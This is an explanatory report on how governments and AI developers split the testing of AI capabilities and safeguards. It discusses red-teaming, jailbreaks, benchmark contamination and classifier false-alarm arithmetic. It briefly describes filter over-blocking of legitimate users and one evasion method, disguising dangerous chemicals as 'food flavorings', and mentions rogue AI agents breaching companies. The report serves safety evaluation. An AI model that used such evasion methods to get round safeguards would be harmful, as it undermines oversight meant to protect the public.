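# How governments and AI developers divide the work of testing AI systems and their safeguards

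## What is being tested, and who tests it?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or knowledge that would help someone make a chemical weapon. Governments now run such tests too. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs them in the United Kingdom, and a centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, runs them in the United States. The US centre has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither body can order a company to change or withhold a product, and both depend on agreements with developers, the companies that build and deploy the most capable ("frontier") models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

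### The model and the system around it

A model is the neural network that training produces. Very few people use one on its own. Someone who opens a chatbot, or buys access for a business, is using a system, which is the model plus the filters, monitors, tools and account rules the developer has added. Testing the model alone can produce quite different results from testing the whole system.

A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in server software and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent people from misusing the model's capabilities. For example, the developer may add a classifier, a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look like part of an attack. The developer may also train the model itself to refuse, ban suspicious accounts, or reserve the strongest tools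 for customers whose identity it has checked.

Testers measuring a model's capability want to test it without safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could have done. In July 2026, UK AISI and the US centre, then called CAISI, jointly evaluated the capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included ExploitBench among its measures. In this benchmark (a standardised test), the model receives a vulnerability and has to develop a working exploit from end to end. The result is a success rate with a 95% confidence interval, which testers can compare with the rates of other models, but it does not measure how well any filter would hold up.

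To measure how well safeguards work, testers leave them all switched on and attack the system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. This is called red-teaming. Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the system to answer a wide range of forbidden requests.

The relative importance of capability and safeguard results depends on the model. If a model can barely write an exploit, its filter has little to block. If it writes exploits easily, the filter matters a great deal, but a developer can alter the filter without retraining the model, so a favourable result may soon be out of date. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the outer filters, so the capability result provides most of the useful information about such a model. CAISI assessed one of these, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 2026.

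### Blocking the wrong people

A filter can also fail by blocking legitimate work. An intruder who wants to exploit a flaw and an engineer who has to repair it may type identical questions. Specialists call knowledge that serves both purposes dual-use. A filter that blocks the engineer has made an error, even though nobody will report it as a security incident.

In a hypothetical example, a product receives a million questions about software security, 1,000 of them from people planning an attack. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious questions and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest would stop 950 malicious questions and 19,980 legitimate ones. Fewer than one in twenty of the blocked questions would be malicious. Customers may abandon such a product, or the developer may soon loosen the classifier to keep them, and a tester who reported only the 95% would miss this problem. "System performance"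 therefore has to cover both rates, because a filter that blocked every request would stop all malicious questions but be useless. The rate of wrongful blocking is hard to estimate without real traffic, which developers have and government testers mostly lack.

A recent chemistry benchmark, DualChem, shows that models are still far from reliably distinguishing legitimate requests from harmful ones. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, developed it with the US centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it consists of 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, but DualChem uses realistic questions that a chemist might ask for good or bad ends. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training then reviewed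 them. The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%.

That result measures capability, but the finding about refusals is more telling. The researchers had expected models to decline when they judged the risk high and the benefit low, and to answer more freely when they judged the reverse. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that they did not see this pattern. Models usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dual-use, and their severity ratings varied widely compared with those of experts. These are the company's own figures, and it is unclear from the account whether the models ran behind the filters of their commercial products. On a narrow reading, the result covers only the models' judgement, not the deployed systems. It still gives a reason to doubt that a developer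 can rely on refusal training alone to distinguish legitimate chemists from people who want to make poisons.

A score of 67% also doesn't show how much a model would help a would-be poisoner. Testers call that help uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a task. A benchmark score describes the model alone, whereas measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. The result depends on who those people are, because a model may help a novice a lot and an expert hardly at all. Official guidance on how to make the comparison is still in draft. NIST published the first public draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November and opened it for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the US government now uses for AI.

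### Two institutes, five names

The British government set up UK AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is the government's main office for frontier AI. Like CAISI, its American counterpart, it has no direct regulatory powers. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The two bodies share research and model testing under a memorandum of understanding.

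The American centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024 NIST set up a consortium alongside it, initially with about 200 industry partners, to gather outside views on how to measure AI safety. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as a pivot away from "safety". ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reproduces a statement in which the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, complained of regulation in the guise of national security and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

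The centre's third name, CAISSI, is part of a wider change of vocabulary. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reported the president's order on 30 September. By 16 October the centre was using the new name to issue guidance jointly with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*).

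The renamings changed the centre's declared purpose more than its daily work. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it kept testing frontier models as it had since the Biden years. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre now runs unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, and checks the adversaries' systems for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that someone could trigger later. CAISSI is also meant to promote the industry it tests, by guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and helping to secure US dominance of international standards.

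### What the companies agreed to

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which makes the Grok models.

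NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the fullest public account of the terms, and it is short. Of the renegotiation it says only that the older partnerships now follow the directives of the secretary of commerce and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme of 2025. It names no clause that changed. On the substance of the agreements it is more useful:

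- CAISI can evaluate a model before the public gets it, and can go on assessing it after release.
- Developers "frequently" hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see the full capability. The word matters, since it describes a common practice and stops short of a duty.
- The two sides carry out research together and share information, and the developer may improve its product as a result, though only if it chooses to.
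- Experts from other parts of government may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security.
- Testing can take place in classified environments.

Testing before release gives the developer time to fix the problems testers find. Testing after release is useful because the filters and tools in the system around the model keep changing, as do the tricks users try. CAISI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, so agencies with secret knowledge of weapons or cyber operations probably contribute the classified work themselves.

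By the time of the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. That is a respectable number for a small office, but it is hard to interpret because NIST gives no breakdown by company, subject or timing. A week of attacks on a finished product might be counted as one evaluation, and so might a single run of a benchmark. The announcement also doesn't mention how often a developer changed something in response.

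No further developer appears to have signed a testing agreement with CAISI since May, though the evidence is thin. NIST's list of AI news, which runs up to the joint guidance of 16 October 2026, shows no new agreement, but it also omits the May ones. According to Transformer, the Department of Commerce removed the section of its website describing the three May agreements before the end of that month, without explanation. Companies that signed the White House accord on AI are not necessarily testing partners. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a report of 3 December, lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at a meeting on how to carry out the accord. Those companies promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January 2027. Meta and Nvidia are therefore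 parties to the accord, but CAISI has not announced either as a testing partner.

All of this is voluntary, as is the framework for testing models' hacking abilities that the White House completed in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported its completion weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies. Developers have commercial reasons to take part. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the May agreements were a form of political insurance for corporate technology buyers, since a supplier out of favour with the Department of Commerce is a risk to its customers. But developers can also decline, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports in September that UK AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

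### Microsoft's case for joint testing

When Microsoft signed with both governments in May 2026, it argued that the arrangement is necessary. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says that the company already does many kinds of testing on its own, but that testing for risks to national security and for large-scale risks to public safety "necessarily must be a collaborative endeavor with governments". Microsoft says such tests depend on technical, scientific and security knowledge "uniquely held" by CAISI, UK AISI and the agencies they work with. Microsoft contributes its experience of building AI systems and running them at global scale. The company argues that combining the two makes both sides better placed to anticipate and manage the risks.

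Microsoft's US and British agreements cover different work. With CAISI and NIST, Microsoft will work on methods of adversarial assessment, which probes a system for unexpected behaviour, potential misuse and ways it can fail. The company compares this to stress-testing a car's airbags and brakes. The partners plan to develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows so that different testers can repeat an evaluation in the same way, and they will draw on work by Microsoft's red team on detecting compromised models. With UK AISI, Microsoft will work on methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and the effectiveness of the safeguards against them. The British agreement also includes research on how conversational AI systems interact with users in sensitive contexts, a topic not closely tied to national security. Microsoft does not specify how many models it will submit under either agreement,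 or when.

DualChem fits awkwardly with the word "uniquely" in Microsoft's argument, because a private company, Scale, organised the writing and checking of the questions, even though chemical weapons are closely tied to national security. The government chose chemistry as the field. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, credited the government with expertise across areas of risk and the power to bring people together, while Scale had the capacity to build the test. This division of labour supports a weaker version of Microsoft's argument, in which governments know better which risks to test for and companies can do much of the testing.

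Even the weaker version of the argument needs evidence, and the statement Microsoft published when it announced the agreements contains no results. It includes no case in which government testers found something Microsoft's own staff had missed, or in which Microsoft's usage data corrected a government estimate. Such cases would support the argument. If joint work mostly found what one side already knew, the agreements might still be worth having for public trust, but the claim that they produce better measurements would be wrong.

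## What can government testers measure that a developer cannot?

Microsoft's word "uniquely" fits nuclear weapons best, because US law keeps much of the relevant knowledge secret. What the government knows about designing a bomb or producing its fuel is largely "restricted data", which a company cannot receive without clearance and permission. In the December 2024 system card for its model o1 (the published report on the model's tests), OpenAI said it had used no classified information or restricted data in its nuclear evaluations, which limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. OpenAI still believed that o1, with its safeguards on, could not meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear weapon, but said a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy, which oversees the US nuclear stockpile.

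Scoring a chatbot's answers about uranium enrichment requires knowing which details weapons programmes struggle with. An evaluator without that knowledge may pass an answer as textbook physics when it contains the one useful detail, or raise the alarm over a method that would never work.

In October 2024, President Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* assigned the testing of AI models for nuclear and radiological risks to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Within 120 days, the NNSA was to seek the capacity to run these tests rapidly and systematically. The plan included classified and unclassified tests, and the classified ones could draw on restricted data.

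### The nuclear classifier

By then NNSA was already red-teaming Anthropic's models. It had started with Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and the pilot later expanded to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Anthropic has described the project but has not said whether the models revealed any dangerous information.

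In August 2025 NNSA and Anthropic announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how they built it. NNSA wrote a list of indicators that distinguish possible weapons work from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share it with Anthropic, whose staff then turned it into a working classifier. Anthropic therefore received conclusions that rest on secret knowledge without receiving the knowledge itself.

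Checking the classifier was harder because NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. They used synthetic data instead. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate many more, some concerning and some benign. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that there were more than 300 synthetic prompts.

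In the test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the other 5.2% of harmful prompts passed as benign.

The result of zero false positives is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test appears to have included few benign prompts. If every error was a missed harmful prompt, the 3.8% overall error rate and 5.2% miss rate imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful (0.038 divided by 0.052). That leaves only about 80 benign prompts in a set of 300, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of innocent conversations would still get all 80 right about one time in eleven. The classifier may also have been trained on the test prompts, since Axios describes the synthetic prompts as material for both training and testing.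 If the same prompts were used for both, the results would overstate the classifier's accuracy.

When Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of real conversations with Claude, it produced some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together and so has more context, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's red team, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, though professional testers writing obviously concerning prompts are probably easier to catch than a careful proliferator. Anthropic gives no error rates for real traffic.

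NNSA supplied the labels for the measurement, so the 94.8% is how often the classifier agreed with a weapons agency about what is worrying. If Anthropic had written the criteria alone, the same percentage would have measured agreement with its own staff's best guess. But NNSA could list only indicators it was free to share. The list may therefore omit any questions that are dangerous for classified reasons, and Anthropic cannot count the omissions.

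Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, doubts that the exercise has much point. She has a background in nuclear safety, and in the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon* she calls Anthropic's promise a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her objection is fair if the classifier is supposed to guard secrets, but weaker if a model could help by gathering and explaining public material or by correcting a user's mistakes. NNSA's year of red-teaming presumably produced evidence on whether a model can help in these ways, and without those results an outsider can't say how much danger the classifier removes.

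### Hiring the experts

Outside the nuclear field, much of the relevant expertise is scarce but not secret. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI's staff of roughly 100 as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers who came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was a senior AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that governments bring "unique capabilities" in national security.

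How much experts add depends on the test. Ilott and Leung describe three methods in *Our First Year*, the institute's account of its work up to November 2024. Automated benchmarks give a quick reading of a model by testing it on hundreds of questions, and experts contribute mainly when the questions are being written. In expert red-teaming, a specialist in the threat works through a scenario with the model and can tell when a partial answer would be enough for the next step. Uplift studies are similar to clinical trials. Experts have to choose tasks that resemble the real danger, but the participants can be novices or computer science students.

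Developers can buy much of this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), from a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, summarises a trial in which Anthropic tested whether Claude helps people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic contracted the participants from two outside firms, SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The summary mentions no government body. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the British and American institutes and with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, which are all private evaluators.

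Private researchers also run uplift studies on their own initiative, so the method is not exclusive to governments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts on biosecurity-relevant tasks. The tasks were computer-based, so the study does not show whether the novices could have done the laboratory work.

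Government testers have limited money, especially in the United States. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. Transformer's July estimate was closer to one-sixth, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is large on either estimate. Transformer also reported that UK AISI has about 100 people, more than three times the American number, which implies that the US centre has about 30 people or fewer to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and foreign models. Borrowing experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce helps, but those experts have other jobs.

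Even the British institute cannot match the companies' pay. Its staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some call a "tour of duty". A developer that wants to hire a virologist or an exploit writer can usually outbid either government. It gains less by hiring a former weapons designer, who is still bound by secrecy after changing jobs.

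### Questions the developer has not seen

Once a test's questions are public, they can end up in the text developers train on, and a model can then score well by recalling the answers. Some developers still rely on public tests for dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of a well-known benchmark on weapons of mass destruction. WMDP-Chem has 408 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing would score 25%. The evaluators calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the labels A, B, C and D as the next word, and count the most probable label as its choice, so the model never has to write an answer.

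A high score on such a test shows that the model has learned some hazardous facts. The report itself says the benchmark does not assess whether a model would give hazardous help in an interactive setting. *SciHazard* (2026), a rival benchmark, says existing tests of scientific danger concentrate on traditional science subjects and measure factual recall more than realistic misuse.

DualChem, which Scale AI released with CAISSI in October 2026, tries to fix both problems. Its questions are deliberately ambiguous. One example, which Scale's Madhu Sehwag gave FedScoop, is about how to synthesise a protein, where the same process could produce something good or something bad. Scale also kept the questions private. Scale's Max Fenkell argued that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, becoming good at the test without becoming equally good at the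 subject.

Keeping DualChem's questions secret matters for its accuracy figures, and at least as much for the finding that models usually answer questions they identify as dual-use. If the 600 questions had been public, a developer could have trained its model to refuse them and little else. The model would then have looked cautious in the test while still answering similar questions from customers.

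A developer can't keep a test secret from itself. It can give the questions to a separate team, but outsiders then have to trust the company's account of the separation. Held-out tests therefore need an outside party, though not necessarily a government. Scale organised the writing of DualChem under a February 2025 research agreement with the US centre, and Fenkell said the company could do the same in any field officials care about. He thinks the government's role is to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

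*CyberDualEval* (2026), a non-government benchmark for hacking, found much the same weakness. The models tested, both closed and open-weight, were not sensitive enough to the difference between low-risk and high-risk requests. The benchmark has 1,290 tasks, made by dividing each of 430 tasks based on software vulnerabilities into three phases: analysing the flaw, producing a proof of concept that shows the flaw is real, and writing an exploit. A "Task Weaponization Score" measures how much a model's response reduces the work still needed for an unauthorised attack. The agreement with DualChem makes the finding more credible, but also suggests that the government's involvement was not needed to discover the weakness.

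Test questions are hard to keep secret because an evaluator testing a closed model normally has to send them to the developer's own servers, where the company could record them. After the first round of testing, a held-out test may depend on the developer's promise not to look at the questions. An evaluator can avoid this with an open-weight model by running it on machines separate from the developer's. For other cases, CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to ExecutiveGov.

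Even a secret test becomes less informative as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that many tasks in these benchmarks no longer provide useful information. Models' recent gains were concentrated in a smaller set of difficult tasks, which the researchers think are the most relevant to real danger. Testers have to keep writing new questions at that level, which is expensive for a centre with $10 million a year.

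### The same test for every company

Developers choose which results to publish, and that choice can considerably change how capable a model appears. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. DeepSeek's own figures indicated that the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. CAISI's tests indicated that it was closer to GPT-5, then about eight months old.

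CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, and two of the benchmarks were held out. One was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles that only a few outsiders may have seen. The other was PortBench, which CAISI built itself to test whether a model can rewrite a software tool in a different programming language. The results on six of the nine benchmarks show where the disagreement comes from.

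| Benchmark | Held out? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | No | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | No | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | No | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 71% | 46% | 32%, partly estimated |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (reasoning) | Yes | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | Yes | 78% | 60% | 44% |

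DeepSeek's model kept pace with Opus 4.6 on the science and mathematics tests but fell well behind on both held-out tests. One explanation is that it had seen public questions, or similar ones, in training. But it also did badly on the hacking benchmark, which was not held out, so part of the gap may reflect weaker skills in fields where DeepSeek chose not to report results.

To turn these scores into a single scale, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

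p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. Because it estimates the difficulties too, it can place a model that attempted only some of the tasks on the same scale, and it filled in DeepSeek's hacking score this way. CAISI then converts ability into points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with an uncertainty of just under 30 points. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

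A single number cannot show that a model scores 97% in mathematics but 32% in hacking. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight, and a different weighting would produce a different lag. The centre also has a mandate to promote American AI, so it is not a disinterested judge of a Chinese model. But it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, gave the models comparable tools and computing budgets, and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to rule out errors in its set-up. These practices make the eight-month estimate more believable than the two-month one, but testers outside government can follow them too. Ellison and colleagues at RAND also used item response theory, and anyone with enough hardware could have downloaded DeepSeek's model and run most of the same tests.

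The word "uniquely" can be defended on the grounds that money does not buy classified knowledge or a fair comparison of rival companies. The point about classified knowledge is right at least for nuclear weapons, where even a very rich developer had to wait for NNSA's list. It is weaker for hacking and chemistry because private specialists can build demanding tests without secrets, though intelligence agencies may know about attackers and plots that no company has heard of.

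Government testers have the greatest advantage in comparing models before release. Anyone can buy access to released models and compare them, as Scale did with about 30. But a developer is unlikely to give a competitor an unreleased model, and even less likely to share a version with weakened safeguards, which CAISI often receives. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to The New York Times. AISI published findings six days after the announcement. An institute with this kind of access to several companies' models can tell whether a new ability is unique to one model or common across frontier models.

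Private evaluators can also get early access, but the Associated Press points out that companies can limit that access or stop using the evaluators. Governments are only partly better placed, because companies give them access voluntarily too. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the agency what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also encouraged to build internal evaluation systems and hire outside firms. A reasonable answer is that governments can compare results across companies, but how much this helps the public depends on what they publish. UK AISI withholds results it considers sensitive, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research. An American business choosing between two models must rely on the developers' own figures, private tests and whatever UK AISI releases.

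## What can a developer measure that government testers cannot?

Government testers who attack a chatbot know which requests are harmful because they wrote them. The developer's filters screen millions of conversations from strangers, nearly all of them innocent. How well the filters work in those conditions depends on how rare dangerous conversations are, and only the developer has the records needed to estimate that.

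### The arithmetic of rare events

When harmful conversations are rare, even an accurate classifier can raise far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations a day with a product and one in a million is harmful, which makes 10 harmful conversations a day. A classifier that detects 95% of them catches 9.5 on an average day. If it also flags one innocent conversation in a thousand, it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, so under 0.1% of its flags are correct.

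In general, if p is the share of conversations that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Harmful conversations are so rare that raising the detection rate (d) barely helps. A perfect detector would catch, on average, one more every two days and still raise 10,000 false alarms a day. Cutting the false-positive rate (f) to 0.01% would reduce the false alarms to 1,000 a day, and almost 1% of flags would be real. At five minutes per flag, review would then take about 10 full-time staff instead of about 100.

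Government testers can estimate d, the share of misuse the classifier flags, by attacking the system, although real offenders may use other methods. They can't measure f, the share of harmless conversations it flags, without ordinary traffic. A developer can run the classifier on yesterday's conversations and count the flags. The developer also knows the daily volume. Nobody knows the exact value of p, the share of conversations that involve misuse. A developer can estimate it from the misuse it finds, but the estimate leaves out whatever it missed.

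A small set of harmless test prompts can't measure a low false-alarm rate as well as real traffic can. The roughly 80 harmless prompts used to test NNSA's nuclear classifier were too few to reliably distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. On a hypothetical service that receives 10 million harmless prompts a day, those rates differ by 9,000 false alarms a day.

### False alarms and running costs in practice

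Anthropic has published figures of this kind for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a written account of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the first generation raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from free and paying users of Claude.ai. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly have been from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers also added 23% to the computing needed to run the model.

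Both drawbacks made the system hard to deploy, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes its successor. The old system judged the user's prompt and the model's answer separately, so attackers could get past it by, for example, having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" to make the answer look innocent on its own. The new classifiers read the answer together with the prompt. Doing this with one large classifier took 50% more computing than the old system, so Anthropic split the work into two stages. A small classifier screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. If the small classifier flags a harmless exchange, that uses some extra computing but doesn't by itself block the customer.

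In the final version, the stage that needs little computation is a linear probe. As the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), the probe takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, which are numbers the model computes anyway, and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Only someone with access to the model's internals can build or test such a probe. For a closed model, that means the developer or someone the developer gives access to.

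Anthropic ran the final version as a shadow deployment on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a classifier scores traffic without affecting users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The paper compares this system with three other designs.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Serious holes found per 1,000 attack queries | Production queries refused |
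|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, as rebuilt for the 2026 study | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One large classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The costs are percentages of what the old classifiers cost, so the final system does not add 3.5% to the cost of running Claude. If the old classifiers still added 23% to that cost, the new ones would add about 0.8%, though this is a rough guess because Anthropic had changed the old system since 2025. The drop in refusals is also smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the old system's 0.38% in 2025, but the old system's rate was only 0.073% in the newer measurement.

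The final system's low cost doesn't seem to have weakened its protection, but the evidence is thin. Attackers hired by Anthropic found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on it. At the old system's rate, they would have found about four on average, but they would still have found one or none about one time in nine by chance.

A refusal rate also overstates the false-alarm rate, because some of those refusals will have been correct. If weapons requests are as rare as most people assume, nearly all the refusals were mistakes, and the two rates are almost equal. Confirming this would require people to read and label a sample of the refused queries.

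The study also shows why outsiders can't easily estimate these rates. Anthropic tuned both the old system and the single large classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with older OpenAI models. On queries from Anthropic's customers, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. A tester with only the public data would have wrongly concluded that the two were equally strict.

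### What offenders do

Developers also see how people who are not testers try to misuse a model. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, compared with 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). This tenfold rise is weak evidence that dangerous misuse increased, because Anthropic has more users now and may detect more of what they do. The older page also describes enforcement of the company's usage policy alone, whereas the newer one covers its terms of service and its rules on which countries may use Claude as well. The newer total may therefore include people who opened an account from an unsupported country along with people who used Claude to write ransomware.

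The older figures include a partial check on wrongful bans. Anthropic received 36,000 appeals in the second half of 2024 and overturned 1,500 bans, about 4% of the appeals. This isn't an error rate for all bans, because few banned users appealed and those who did were probably more likely than the rest to be innocent.

Smaller, more detailed samples are more useful for understanding how attackers work. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and mapped what each had done onto MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. It found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. It also concluded that the more dangerous attackers now stand out for their orchestration (roughly, how well they get AI to run the steps of an attack together) rather than their technical skill.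 Anthropic then updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users and extended its probes to cover the warning signs it had found.

A government tester could have guessed that orchestration would matter, but would not have known that it distinguished actual offenders. This is probably the best argument for deployment data. A red team tends to attack in ways its members find natural, and 832 real cases can help correct for that tendency. But the cases aren't a random sample, because Anthropic chose those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. They may over-represent people who used Claude at length, and they leave out anyone Anthropic never caught.

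Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a wider range of misuse, with case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate, so governments receive some of the information. Case studies can show that a kind of misuse happens and how, but not how often, and Anthropic decides which cases to publish.

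### Finding and closing holes

When someone finds a vulnerability, the developer can record when it learned of the problem, when it had a fix, and when the fix reached every user. An outside tester can only repeat the attack from time to time and note when it stops working. The tester may not know whether the model improved, a filter caught the attack, or the developer banned the tester's account.

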